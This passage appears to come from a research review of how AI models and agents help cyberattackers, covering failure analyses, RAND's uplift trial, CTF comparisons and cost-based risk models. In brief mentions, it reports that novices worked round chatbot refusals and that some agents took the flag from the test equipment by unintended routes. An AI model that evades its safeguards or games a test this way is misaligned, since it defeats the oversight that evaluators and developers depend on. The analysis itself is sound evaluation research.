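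Koyalwar has strong evidence that the models rarely failed because they lacked the main idea. He has weaker evidence that they had all the knowledge they needed, since a model can name a vulnerability and still lack a detail the attack depends on. The wrongly encoded character could have been a slip or a gap in the model's knowledge of how websites read forms. Koyalwar also says that more methodology would not have changed the outcome of the 53 runs that had found the weakness, but he did not rerun them with better instructions. He read the runs alone, so nobody knows how often a second reader would have classified them differently.

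A success did not always show that a model could exploit the weakness being tested. In half of the successes, the model took a route that the websites' designers had not intended, and some models got the string from the testing equipment instead of the target.

Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, had two people classify 200 failed runs by five older agents. They found a more even division:

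| Type of failure | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Missing tool or wrong command | 26% |
| Misread output or missing knowledge | 16% |
| Forgetting earlier findings | 18% |
| Committing too early to one line of attack | 16% |
| Poor balance between exploring and attacking | 12% |
| Completing stages but failing to join them | 12% |

Deng and colleagues think better tools and documentation can fill the gaps in the top two rows, which account for 42 per cent of the failures. When they gave one agent the tool documentation it lacked, its success rate on 104 web challenges rose from 27 to 38 per cent. So some agents that seem unable to carry out an attack do need more information. But the same agent reached 42 per cent without the extra documentation when the newer GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o. A stronger model may already contain much of the information in the documentation, which would help explain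 why the Florida State agent gained so little.

The other 58 per cent were failures of planning and memory, which became more common as tasks got longer. Better tools or documentation could have resolved 68 per cent of the failures on web challenges that took one to three steps, but only 21 per cent of those on a simulated company network that required five to ten. Deng and colleagues expected planning and memory failures to persist as models improved. The success of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, a much longer task, suggests that they were too pessimistic.

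### How much of the failure belongs to the set-up

Some runs fail because of the elicitation gap rather than a missing ability, so every measured success rate is a minimum estimate of what the model can do. Koyalwar used two measures to try to separate these explanations for his own results, but the measures differed by a factor of about five, and he left the question open.

Researchers can show that a gap exists by improving the set-up without retraining the model. UK AISI did this when it raised one model's success rate on cyber tasks by nearly ten percentage points. Over two weeks, its staff improved the tool through which the model ran commands, rewrote the model's standing instructions and reorganised the scaffold to cope with longer tasks. The improved scaffold could also reach a 25 per cent success rate with about 13 per cent of the tokens that an unoptimised one needed. The model's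 weights did not change, so the original lower score partly reflected the set-up.

The institute changed the tool, the instructions and the scaffold's structure together, so the experiment was not a clean ablation, and the published result does not show how much each change contributed. The new instructions included information about common attack patterns, so some of the ten points may have come from added declarative knowledge.

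SkillsBench provides a cleaner comparison because it ran the same model on the same tasks in two scaffolds. Without Skills, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 43.0 per cent of the tasks in Anthropic's own scaffold and 42.1 per cent in OpenHands, an independent one. With Skills, it solved 61.2 and 53.1 per cent respectively. The scaffold made little difference until the model had documents to use, when the gap grew to about eight points. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro showed a similar pattern. An evaluator who tested only OpenHands would have underestimated how much written procedures could help.

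### Whether "procedural" names one thing

These studies use "procedural" for several different things. The flood Skill and the CTF templates gave an agent information about which method suits a problem, which is factual even though it concerns how to proceed. The documentation that Deng and colleagues supplied explained how to write commands, which is also factual, as are many of the procedural questions in CSEBenchmark. Some Skills contain a script that does part of the work, so the agent gets a tool and may not need to understand the procedure.

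*SecRespond* (2026) comes closer to isolating written procedure. It tested agents that investigate break-ins and gave them general routines drawn from a security team's experience, but no facts about the particular cases. The routines improved the agents' planning more than anything else, especially for models that had planned badly, but many failures remained. ACT predicts a similar result for human beginners who work from written rules.

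Carrying out a plan is a separate ability that includes remembering what an earlier step revealed, noticing that a command failed, and giving up on an approach that is not working. The model that contacted the wrong machine 24 times already had the right name in its context, so another document containing that name would probably not have helped. Of the abilities called "procedural", this one best fits the definition of skill as successful performance, but experiments that add text are poorly suited to measuring it.

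Strong models seem to gain little from written procedures on tasks where the computer quickly exposes their mistakes, although the only direct test with offensive tasks was too small and too easy to establish this. Documents help more when they contain something the model does not know and cannot discover. Weaker models may also gain more. In one comparison from *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (2026), written skills added 14.2 points to a small model's score and 3.1 to GPT-5.4's. But the weakest model in SkillsBench gained the least, perhaps because it could not use what it read.

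For an evaluator, the cause of a failure matters more than whether it counts as procedural. If a model fails because it lacks a manual, an attacker can supply one, so evaluators should try that before concluding that the model is incapable. If a model fails because it loses track of its own findings, fixing the problem takes better software around the model or a more capable model. An unskilled attacker may be unable to write that software but can use a published scaffold.

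## Trials with people, and the same tasks given to agents

A benchmark measures a model's abilities, but uplift depends on how people use the model. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) note that studies of uplift typically use a randomised controlled trial, in which researchers randomly assign participants to work with or without AI. If the groups are large, they will be about equally experienced and patient, so a big difference in their results probably comes from the AI.

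Suppose an employer gives each of 100 office workers a laptop that will not connect to the network, and gives half of them a chatbot as well. If 20 of the 50 without the chatbot fix the connection and 30 of the 50 with it do, the uplift is 20 percentage points. Nobody could work out that figure from the chatbot's score on networking questions, because it also depends on the workers. Some would have found the answer with a search engine, others describe the fault so badly that the chatbot gives them the wrong advice, and a few get the right advice but plug the cable into the wrong socket. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, point out that benchmarks do not measure whether novices can get expert-level help from a model and apply it over a long task.

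Trials have weaknesses too. They take months, so the models tested are often out of date by the time the results appear. They also estimate an average effect, whereas the main worry may be the rare person AI turns into a competent attacker. If AI raised the share of novices who could complete an attack from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, then in a trial with 80 people in each group, there would probably be no successes in the group without AI and at most two in the group with it.

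Early work on people who use chatbots to hack was tentative. The Atlantic Council's *Hacking with AI* (2024) examined where AI might help different types of attacker in each phase of an attack. It found that safeguards seemed to make chatbots less useful to novices who wanted high-level instructions, although even novices found ways round them. In an experiment for Meta's CyberSecEval 3 (2024), 62 company employees attempted one challenge with only the internet and then a second with Meta's Llama 3 as well, and showed no significant gain. Everyone had the AI second, so its effect was hard to separate from the effects of practice and tiredness.

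### RAND's trial

UK AISI commissioned RAND to run a larger and better-controlled experiment, which Aguirre and colleagues published in May 2026. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 participants attempted challenges in network operations, exploiting operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The challenges formed three complete attack chains of differing difficulty, and participants had eight hours to work on them. Half the participants had no AI, and the other half could use leading chatbots of the time, including OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

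| Effect of AI | Novices | Technical participants |
|---|---|---|
| Completion of the easiest chain | 18 points higher | 5 points higher |
| Speed of those who completed a challenge | 2.2 times faster | 1.4 times faster |

Few of the trial's estimates of uplift were statistically significant, and the speed differences were not. A gain of 18 points sounds large, but the groups were small. Suppose that each group had 39 novices, about half its members, and that 30 per cent of them completed the easiest chain without AI and 48 per cent with it. The 95 per cent margin of error on the gain would be:

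1.96 × √(0.30 × 0.70 ÷ 39 + 0.48 × 0.52 ÷ 39) ≈ 0.21, or 21 points

A gain of 18 points with that margin is compatible with no effect and with an effect of nearly 40 points. The evidence for a difference between novices and technical participants is even weaker, because the comparison combines the errors of two estimates. If there were as many technical participants as novices, the 13-point difference between their gains would have a margin of about 30 points. Aguirre and colleagues see a possible sign of "skill-levelling", in which AI helps the least skilled most, as other studies have found. But technical participants may have had less room to improve on the easiest chain.

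The speed figures cover only people who finished a challenge, and AI may have changed who did. If it helped some slow novices finish, they would lower the AI group's average speed, and the figure of 2.2 would understate the benefit.

Almost no one completed the harder chains, which rules out a large benefit from the chatbots of 2025 in those conditions but not a small one. Even if none of 78 people had succeeded, the true success rate could still have been nearly 4 per cent.

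The meaning of the results also depends on what the control group could use. RAND's summary describes the group only as having no access to AI. If its members could search the web, the trial compared chatbots with what an attacker already has. Otherwise, some of the novices' 18 points may have come from information anyone can look up, which would make the uplift from AI smaller than it appears.

Refusals, on the other hand, slowed participants down, so the trial may understate what the same models could do for an attacker who had removed their safeguards. Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse to answer them, and 40 per cent of those people, about one in five of the whole AI group, needed three or more follow-up messages. The measured uplift is still the right figure for someone who uses a company's chatbot in the ordinary way, because refusals are part of that product.

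### Onboarding and execution

Aguirre and colleagues call the novices' larger gains on the first questions of each chain "onboarding" uplift, as opposed to "execution" uplift, which would improve performance throughout the chain.

To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose a chain has five questions. Without AI, half of the novices get through the first, and 80 per cent of those remaining get through each later one. Onboarding help might raise the first figure to 75 per cent and leave the others unchanged. Execution help might raise every figure by a tenth, to 55 per cent and 88 per cent. The table shows how many novices would get past each question.

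| Question | No AI | Onboarding help | Execution help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 75% | 55% |
| 2 | 40% | 60% | 48% |
| 3 | 32% | 48% | 43% |
| 4 | 26% | 38% | 37% |
| 5 | 20% | 31% | 33% |

Onboarding help gives novices a 25-point lead at the first question, which shrinks to about 10 points by the last, while the lead from execution help grows from 5 points to more than 12. The final results are so similar that a trial counting only completions could hardly distinguish the two kinds of help, which is a good reason to record progress along the way. If almost no novice can answer the last question, completion stays near zero with either kind of help, as in RAND's harder chains.

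One possible explanation is that the chatbots gave novices enough declarative knowledge to get through the opening questions, but the novices then lacked the procedural skill to go further. This explanation equates onboarding with facts and execution with skill. Anderson's theory of learning would support it, because eight hours leaves little time for the practice that turns instructions into skill.

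RAND attributes the early gains to some combination of basic skills and motivation, which fits that reading only loosely. An encouraging answer may keep someone working who would otherwise have given up, and that person may solve more questions without becoming any better at solving them. The pattern could also have two more mundane causes. Fewer people reached the later questions, so a benefit there would be harder to detect. The chatbots may also have given worse advice on the harder material, in which case the limits of both the model and the novice affected the results.

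Onboarding can raise the overall risk even if execution does not improve. If AI doubled the number of people who seriously tried to break into networks, and each person's chance of success stayed the same, the number of break-ins would double. Aguirre and colleagues therefore advise developers to avoid enabling new would-be attackers and companies to prepare for more persistent ones. They also recommend focusing measurement on bottleneck tasks.

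### The same challenges given to agents

In June 2026, Sperisen and colleagues reported that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, solved each of RAND's challenges in under an hour, at a total cost of less than $20. They ran it with the 4.6 versions of Sonnet and Opus. Their prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and they did little more than work around processes that had hung.

The retest does not separate the benefit of newer models from that of letting them act, but the first may have been large. The trial's chatbots were leading models of August 2025, while the agent ran on models available in April 2026. At UK AISI's estimated doubling time of 4.7 months, models' time horizons would have grown over those eight months by a factor of:

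2^(8 ÷ 4.7) ≈ 3.3

Models that can handle tasks about three times as long would probably have helped RAND's participants more, even if used only as chatbots. UK AISI calls its curve an imperfect model, so the threefold figure is only a rough guide to how much of the improvement came from newer models.

The retest also had no control group and no novices. The researchers kept their prompts simple, but they knew that each challenge had a solution, and they could recognise when a process had hung. A novice might wait an hour for a hung process, or believe an agent that wrongly reported success. RAND concludes that these attacks are now within reach of anyone who can install Claude Code. That is a reasonable inference, but only a trial with novices could confirm it.

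One model took advantage of progress that a different model had already made on the target systems, which saved it time and money. Sperisen and colleagues treat this as a warning to organisations that only partly repair a system after a break-in. Some of the reported times and costs may also be too low for an agent that starts from scratch.

The result is important despite these objections. An attacker doesn't care whether success comes from a better model or a better way of using it. The models in the retest also weren't the limit of what AI could do. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that newer models from OpenAI have beaten UK AISI's hardest range. The objections matter for the distinction between facts and skill, because a better adviser and a willing agent would remove different obstacles.

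### The same models as assistants and as agents

To isolate the effect of delegation, researchers would need to use the same models as assistants and as agents. Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, came close at a 24-hour university competition with 17 new challenges worth 7,700 points. Of the 95 competitors, 41 joined the study and could use an AI assistant built on three Claude models. Tang and colleagues also gave the challenges to four agent scaffolds, each running the same three models. The table shows how many challenges each combination solved.

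| Scaffold | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.1 | Haiku 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary security agent | 12 | 10 | 3 |
| Claude Code | 11 | 8 | 3 |
| NYU agent | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Cybench agent | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The best combination scored 4,900 points, enough for second place among the human teams, in about four hours of running time and for less than $100. The competitors had access to the same models, so newer models were not the reason it beat nearly every team. RAND's participants had also been able to use Opus 4.1. RAND's challenges were different, so the scores do not apply to them, but a model that advised those participants could already solve many challenges by itself when allowed to act.

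The table also shows that delegating to an agent helps little if the model is weak or the scaffold (the software around the model) is unsuitable. Haiku 3.5 never solved more than three challenges, and Sonnet 4.5 solved between 3 and 12 depending on the scaffold. A novice who delegates the work therefore depends on someone else having built a good agent.

Tang and colleagues examined 2,299 messages to find out why people got less from the same models. Before the competition, most competitors expected to work with the assistant by trial and error. During it, the most common approach was to paste in the whole challenge and ask for a solution. When the assistant proposed a command, competitors typically ran it and reported the output within 23 seconds, and they rejected fewer than 1 per cent of its suggestions. The challenge author thought these players were acting as an interface between the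 AI and the computer. They left the reasoning to the assistant and entered its commands themselves, which an agent does faster and without omitting parts of error messages.

Familiarity with AI partly explained why some competitors did much better than others. Experienced AI users succeeded in 62 per cent of the tasks they took to the assistant, compared with 27 per cent for inexperienced users. Among people who knew little about security challenges but a lot about AI, 64 per cent reached middling or high scores. Of those who knew little about either, 85 per cent solved at most one challenge. The groups were small and people rated themselves, but the results suggest that skill at directing a model can partly replace skill at hacking.

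People with little AI experience accounted for 91 per cent of the cases in which safeguards stopped the assistant, often because they had worded a request badly. The agents did not have this problem. Some refusals in RAND's trial may also have depended partly on how participants worded their requests.

One competitor with no experience in any of the subjects used the assistant as a tutor, repeatedly asking for explanations and applying them to the next task, and finished second among the competitors with no experience. The competitor later said that the greatest obstacle had been not knowing what to ask. This is more a lack of facts than of skill, and an agent removes the obstacle by asking its own questions.

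Human expertise still helped the proprietary agent. Its developers reran it on the five challenges it had failed, with a person watching and occasionally stepping in. It solved two of them, which raised its score to 5,700, enough to have won the competition. On one of the two, the agent had used up its budget trying to fix a problem it could have avoided, and a person with relevant experience directed it to another approach. Noticing that an approach isn't working is a skill in the strict sense, and here a person could supply it by stepping in only occasionally.

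The comparison between people and agents was not randomised. The agents had up to three attempts at each challenge, and the leading human teams may have included people outside the study who used other tools or none. The assistant also had tools and reference material, so it was more than a plain chatbot. The results show that the way people use the same model can matter a great deal, but they don't show how much of RAND's improvement came from delegation.

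### Teams that chose to use AI

A much larger comparison comes from Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking competitions and sells security training. In November 2025 it held a 72-hour contest with 36 challenges, in which some teams used AI agents under human supervision. Hack The Box's *AI-Augmented vs Human-Only Cybersecurity Performance Benchmark Report*, published in March 2026, covers the 1,078 teams that attempted at least one challenge, 120 with AI and 958 without.

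| Teams compared | Solve rate with AI, relative to human-only teams | Extra speed with AI |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3.2 times | 43% |
| Top 10% | 2.3 times | 186% |
| Top 5% | 1.69 times | 312% |

AI's lead in challenges solved was largest across the whole field and smallest among the best teams, while its lead in speed was larger among higher-ranked teams. In Google DeepMind's terms, there was mostly capability uplift across the field and mostly throughput uplift at the top, because the best people could already solve the challenges. The best human team solved all 36, and the best AI team solved 32.

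The benefit to weaker teams was less clear. In its press release, Hack The Box says that low-performing AI teams were 12.5 per cent slower than their human-only counterparts and often got stuck in loops. It also says that AI helped lower-ranked teams solve meaningfully more challenges. The two findings may be connected, because the company measured speed only among teams that solved a challenge. If AI helped struggling teams solve challenges they would otherwise have abandoned, their slow successes would lower the average speed. So the data do not show that weak teams were worse off with AI, although they suggest that an agent needs some supervision.

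The figure of 3.2 depends on an unusual calculation. Hack The Box divided the AI teams' solve rate by the human teams' solve rate for each challenge, then averaged the ratios. If AI teams solved one challenge 50 per cent of the time and human teams 40 per cent, the ratio would be 1.25. If the rates on a second challenge were 5 and 1 per cent, the ratio would be 5. The average ratio would be about 3.1, although AI teams would have solved only a third more overall (27.5 per cent against 20.5). In the actual results, among teams that solved at least one challenge, AI teams solved 27 per cent of the challenges and human teams 16 per cent, a ratio of about 1.7.

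The results for the best teams may also be based on very few teams. If Hack The Box took the top 5 per cent of each group separately, it compared about six AI teams with about 48 human ones.

Self-selection is a bigger problem than the arithmetic. Nobody assigned AI to these teams at random, and people who can set up an agent for a hacking contest probably know more about computers than the average entrant. Later company figures in ITPro's *Top security teams use AI agents, says Hack The Box* support this suspicion. They show that 68 per cent of the top 25 teams had an AI agent, although agents made up only 2.7 per cent of accounts. Agents may have lifted those teams to the top, or strong teams may have been quicker to adopt them. Comparisons between years have a similar problem. Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* reports that fifteen teams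 cleared every challenge at the 2026 event, up from three in 2025, but notes that the challenges, entrants, preparation and tools had all changed too.

Hack The Box also has a commercial interest in the conclusion, because it sells training and tells security executives that AI is useful only when trained staff use it. This doesn't make the figures wrong, and Tang and colleagues also found that unskilled users got less from AI. But the advice to invest in human skill would need support from a trial that randomly assigned the same agents to skilled and unskilled people.

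### Advice, delegation and the laboratory

A simple calculation shows how delegation could explain why chatbots helped novices so little and agents appear to offer so much. If the two chances in each case are independent, and managing an agent means setting it up and supervising it:

success with advice = chance that the advice is right × chance that he can carry it out

success with an agent = chance that the agent can do the task × chance that he can manage the agent

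According to the argument from delegation, lack of skill limits an attacker only in work that he has to do himself. A novice who gets the right advice 90 per cent of the time but can follow it only 10 per cent of the time succeeds in 9 per cent of attempts, and perfect advice would raise this only to 10 per cent. If he instead delegated the task to an agent that can do it 60 per cent of the time, and managed the agent properly in 90 per cent of attempts, he would succeed in 54 per cent, even though the agent is right less often than the adviser.

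Biology offers a test because some of its work happens on a computer and some at a laboratory bench, where a chatbot cannot do the physical work. Hong and colleagues report a trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks without human guidance. All of them had internet access, and 77 also had leading AI models from mid-2025 with the safety filters off. Four of those 77 (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without AI (6.6 per cent). The difference was not statistically significant.

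In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices computer-based biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with AI also outscored experts on three of the four question sets that experts had taken, although the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question. Only part of the study was randomised, and ten people, who alternated between having AI and not, answered most of the question sets.

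The argument from delegation predicts both results. On the computer tasks, the models alone often did better than the novices using them, so a novice could have done better by giving the model the whole problem and using its answer unchanged. In the laboratory, a novice had to turn every answer into physical actions. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model, perhaps because videos can show physical techniques that written answers only describe.

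But the studies differed in more than the chance to delegate. Zhang and colleagues mostly scored answers to questions, while Hong and colleagues required a sequence of difficult tasks, and few people complete a long sequence even when AI helps with each part. The laboratory trial found signs of a benefit in the intermediate steps. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people completed the step in the AI group than in the comparison group, which resembles RAND's onboarding uplift. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made people about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95 per cent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

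A later reanalysis, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), also challenges the idea that the novices failed for lack of hands-on skill. It examined one task that began with a planning step on the computer. Of the 77 people with AI, 60 requested materials and 12 eventually succeeded. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 as having requested the right materials, which made the bench work look like the obstacle. But laboratory notebooks showed that only 29 had used a plan that could have worked.

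The two readings divide the same failures differently:

original reading: 56/60 × 12/56 = 93% × 21% = 20%

reanalysis: 29/60 × 12/29 = 48% × 41% = 20%

In the first trial, nearly everyone had the right plan, but only about one in five could carry it out. In the second, poor planning reduced success about as much as poor physical skill did. The 41 per cent may be too high an estimate for the whole group, because people who found a workable plan may also have been better at bench work. Still, many participants failed at a step that required no physical skill, and the models had often given them wrong advice. In the reanalysis, 2026 models no longer made several of those mistakes.

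Better models could therefore help people in the laboratory just by getting the plan right. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that in UK AISI's studies, novices with AI could succeed at hard laboratory tasks. The laboratory trial's near-zero gain reflects the models of 2025 as well as the limits of advice, just as RAND's retest reflects better models as well as delegation. In hacking, however, the plan and its execution both happen on a computer, so a capable agent can take over both. The user still has to manage the agent, and no published trial has yet tested how well novices chosen at random can do that.

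## Models of where attackers are held back

Trials measure how well people do on tasks that researchers chose. Analysts build risk models to judge whether those tasks are also the ones that stop real attackers. They split an attack into parts and estimate how likely, costly or harmful each part is.

### A three-stage chain

Suppose that an attacker has a 0.9 chance of getting through the first stage of an attack, 0.2 for the second and 0.8 for the third. If the stages are independent, the chance of completing the attack is the product, 0.144. An analyst can look for the bottleneck by improving one stage at a time:

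| Change | Calculation | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.8 | 0.144 |
| Perfect the first stage | 1 × 0.2 × 0.8 | 0.16 |
| Perfect the third stage | 0.9 × 0.2 × 1 | 0.18 |
| Raise the second stage to 0.8 | 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 | 0.576 |

Doubling the chance of success at any stage would double the total chance, but only the second stage's chance is low enough to double. Raising a stage's chance to 100% would multiply the total by 1 divided by that stage's current chance, which is 1.11 for the first stage, 5 for the second and 1.25 for the third.

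The answer also depends on how much AI can help at each stage. If AI could raise the chance of success at the second stage only from 0.2 to 0.22 but could raise it to 1 at the third, helping with the third would increase the overall chance of success more (to 0.18, against 0.158). AI therefore does not always add the most danger at the stage attackers find hardest.

Multiplying the chances assumes that an attacker who gets through one stage is no more likely than anyone else to get through the next. But attackers differ in ability. Suppose that a fifth of them are experts who pass every stage and that nobody else passes the second. The average chances could still be 0.9, 0.2 and 0.8, but the overall success rate would be 0.2 rather than their product, 0.144. Raising the chance of passing the first or third stage to 1 would not change that rate, because the experts already pass both and everyone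 else still fails the second.

AI also links the stages, because a better model usually helps with several at once. If it halved the failures at every stage, the success rate would rise by 37 percentage points, to 0.513. Adding up the gains from helping each stage separately gives only 31 points. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, reports that most current risk models assume independence even though it is rarely justified. Modelling the links takes a lot of work, since five estimated quantities form ten pairs that might be linked, and ten quantities form 45.

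The chain also allows for only one route and one attempt, and it leaves out the defender's reactions. An attacker who cannot get through the second stage may be able to buy access from a criminal who can, which leaves two stages and a success rate of 0.72. He can also attack more targets. If he tried ten similar ones, with an independent 0.144 chance at each, he would have a 79 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Defenders adapt as well, sometimes during a single attack. Bayesian networks, diagrams in which the probability of one event depends on others, can include defences, but Jackson and colleagues note that the standard version cannot represent a loop in which each side keeps responding to the other.

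### Pricing an attack

Rodriguez and colleagues locate bottlenecks in the stages of an attack that have demanded a great deal of time, money or expertise. They argue that the main danger of advanced AI is a collapse in these costs. They compare tracking this change to measuring inflation. Statisticians price the same basket of groceries each year, and evaluators could similarly estimate the cost of a basket of typical attacks to see how AI changes it.

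The Google DeepMind team chose seven typical attacks, or archetypes, for the basket after examining more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with Google's data on security breaches. The archetypes include phishing (sending messages that trick people into giving an attacker access), malicious software, and floods of traffic that knock a website offline. The recorded attempts show where attackers asked AI for help, but not whether they were stuck at that point or whether the help worked.

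The team then asked ten of Google's offensive security experts to price 13 major past attacks, such as the 2017 WannaCry outbreak. For each phase, the experts estimated the expenses and days of work a typical Google security expert would need to repeat the attack without AI. The team valued labour at a salary of $500,000 and counted a phase as a bottleneck if it took at least 10 per cent of the total cost.

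| Phase | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Weaponization (preparing the tools of the attack) | 9 | 36% |
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19% |
| Actions on objectives | 5 | 18% |
| Exploitation | 4 | 10% |
| Delivery | 4 | 8% |
| Command and control (directing the machines taken over) | 3 | 6% |
| Installation | 2 | 3% |

The sample is small, so a single attack can shift an average considerably. Without SolarWinds, a 2020 espionage campaign, the share for actions on objectives falls from 18 to 11 per cent.

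Relieving a bottleneck in cost has a more limited effect than relieving one in the chance of success, because the costs of an attack's stages are added together, while their chances of success are multiplied. If AI made weaponization free, an average attack would still cost 64 per cent as much as before, so the same budget would pay for about 1.6 times as many attacks. In the three-stage chain, by contrast, help with one stage quadrupled the success rate.

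Rodriguez and colleagues divide attacks by phase and cost, not by kind of knowledge, and they treat knowledge as only one part of cost. Their survey excludes differences in knowledge because it estimates the cost of every phase for someone who already has an expert's skills. A novice may never complete a phase that takes an expert one afternoon. The percentages therefore help to estimate throughput uplift for experts, but they do not show what novices lack.

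To test the skills needed at the bottlenecks, the team chose 50 private challenges from Pattern Labs (now Irregular). Gemini 2.0 Flash, then an experimental model, solved 11 of them, including one of the 12 hardest. Its success rate ranged from about 6 per cent on exploiting vulnerabilities to 40 per cent on operational security, which includes avoiding detection.

Those scores are now only of historical interest, but their order is worth comparing with Irregular's later results for GPT-6 Astra, which scored 100 per cent on vulnerabilities and 52 per cent on evasion. The tests were different, so the comparison is rough. Still, evaluators should not assume that the same phase will hold back the next generation of models.

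Rodriguez and colleagues wanted to use such scores to estimate how much AI reduces an attacker's costs. A solved challenge does not by itself show how many days of work the model would save on a real attack.

### Nine models of annual harm

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, estimate harm in dollars. For each of nine kinds of attack, they multiply four factors:

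expected annual harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × harm per successful attack

The nine models range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Murray and colleagues started from Google DeepMind's archetypes but found that some, such as phishing, describe only one step of an attack.

The models calculate the chance of success from the steps of each attack, using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that groups attackers' behaviour under 14 objectives. Experts estimate the chance of achieving each relevant objective, given that the attacker has achieved the one before. These estimates partly account for the dependence between steps, since an attacker who has got through a hard step is probably more skilled than average. The models still make the simplifying assumptions that every step is necessary, that each step either succeeds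 or fails, and that defenders do not respond to attackers' use of AI.

Two benchmarks, CyBench and BountyBench, connect AI to the four factors. BountyBench uses 40 real vulnerabilities from programmes that pay people to report them. Experts look at the hardest task that a hypothetical AI model can solve and estimate each factor for attackers who have that model. Murray and colleagues considered 24 benchmarks and rejected most of them, often because multiple-choice questions are unrealistic. CSEBenchmark was among those they did not use, so the estimates are not based on its separate scores for factual and procedural knowledge.

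Of the four factors, skill directly affects the chance of success at each step and the number of attackers, since more people can attempt an attack that requires less skill. The number of attempts depends more on time, equipment and the risk of arrest, and the harm depends largely on the victim.

A change in total harm does not show whether anyone's skill has changed. Suppose 100 attackers each make ten attempts a year, each attempt has a 0.144 chance of success, and each success causes $50,000 of harm. The expected annual harm is $7.2 million. It would double if the chance of success at the second stage of the chain rose from 0.2 to 0.4, or if the number of attackers doubled while their skill stayed the same.

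The factors also affect one another. If AI attracted another 100 attackers, many would probably be novices. If these new attackers succeeded in only 2 per cent of attempts, they would add $1 million of harm, but the average success rate would fall from 14.4 to 8.2 per cent. Anyone tracking only the success rate would think the danger had declined. The onboarding uplift in RAND's trial could have this effect outside the laboratory. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) uses a similar formula to compare harm with and without AI, and separates changes in the number of attacks, their success rate and the harm from each.

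The way analysts set up a model can also hide skill at particular steps. In some of the nine models, Murray and colleagues treat preparation as always successful, because an attacker who fails at it never launches an attack. Failed preparation then appears as fewer attempts, and good preparation appears as a higher chance of success at later steps. A reader who saw no effect of AI on preparation in these models could wrongly conclude that AI does not help with it.

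### From benchmark scores to dollars

Nine human experts made estimates for only one of the nine models. That model describes criminals attacking small companies with ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Each expert had to provide 50 estimates with explanations. For the other eight models, Murray and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different experts, and one person checked the results for implausible values.

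AI increased the estimated harm in seven of the nine models. Neither skilled nor unskilled attackers consistently benefited more, and no single factor was the main cause of the increase across the models. Simulated experts supplied most of these estimates, so the results are weak evidence about which attackers benefit. The estimated harm fell in the other two models, partly because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which lowered the average. The fall is therefore poor evidence that AI makes those attacks less dangerous.

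Both groups made estimates for the ransomware model. The simulated experts stayed within 15 per cent of the human ones on probabilities, but were up to 70 per cent lower on quantities such as the number of attackers. Multiplying the estimates together magnifies these differences. If two factors are each 70 per cent lower, the total is about 11 times lower (1 ÷ (0.3 × 0.3) ≈ 11). The two groups' estimates of how much AI would increase total harm sometimes differed by more than a factor of ten.

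Human experts also disagree with one another. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), a forerunner of the nine models, experts estimated how likely a criminal group would be to develop and deploy malicious software if it had an AI model that could solve a given CyBench task. The chance without AI was 25 per cent. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) reports that two human panels differed by an average of 16.6 percentage points on the same tasks.

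Lorenz and Fritz also repeated the ransomware estimates with their own simulated experts and traced one disagreement to the wording of a question. The briefing gave a 30 per cent chance that a victim would pay and a payment of $550,000 when one did. The question was about the size of a payment, but most of the simulated experts multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000. With a clearer question, one of the two AI models gave estimates within 6 per cent of the human median.

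Lorenz and Fritz found that simulated experts can predict benchmark scores accurately. Researchers can check those predictions against known results, but they have no comparable way to check estimates of how much real harm a score implies. Jackson, Murray and colleagues point out that the catastrophes that concern people most have not happened and that records of ordinary attacks are poor. They also worry about circular reasoning when an AI model estimates the danger of similar models.

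Murray and colleagues included a forward-looking case in which AI solves every task in both benchmarks. Anthropic's Mythos has since completed all of CyBench, so estimates tied to that benchmark can no longer reflect further progress.

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures to make decisions, and think the models are more useful for comparisons. Two risk models may disagree about total harm but agree on which defence would reduce it most. Jackson and colleagues suggest that this agreement may matter more than accurate totals.

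### Whether capability is enough

Before the nine models appeared, Lukošiūtė and Swanda criticised using capability tests to measure risk. They divide risk assessment into identifying a hazard, estimating how often it will occur and estimating the damage. A capability test identifies a hazard but provides only part of the frequency estimate. How often attackers use a model also depends on whether it saves them money, lets them reach more victims, is easy to use and helps them avoid detection.

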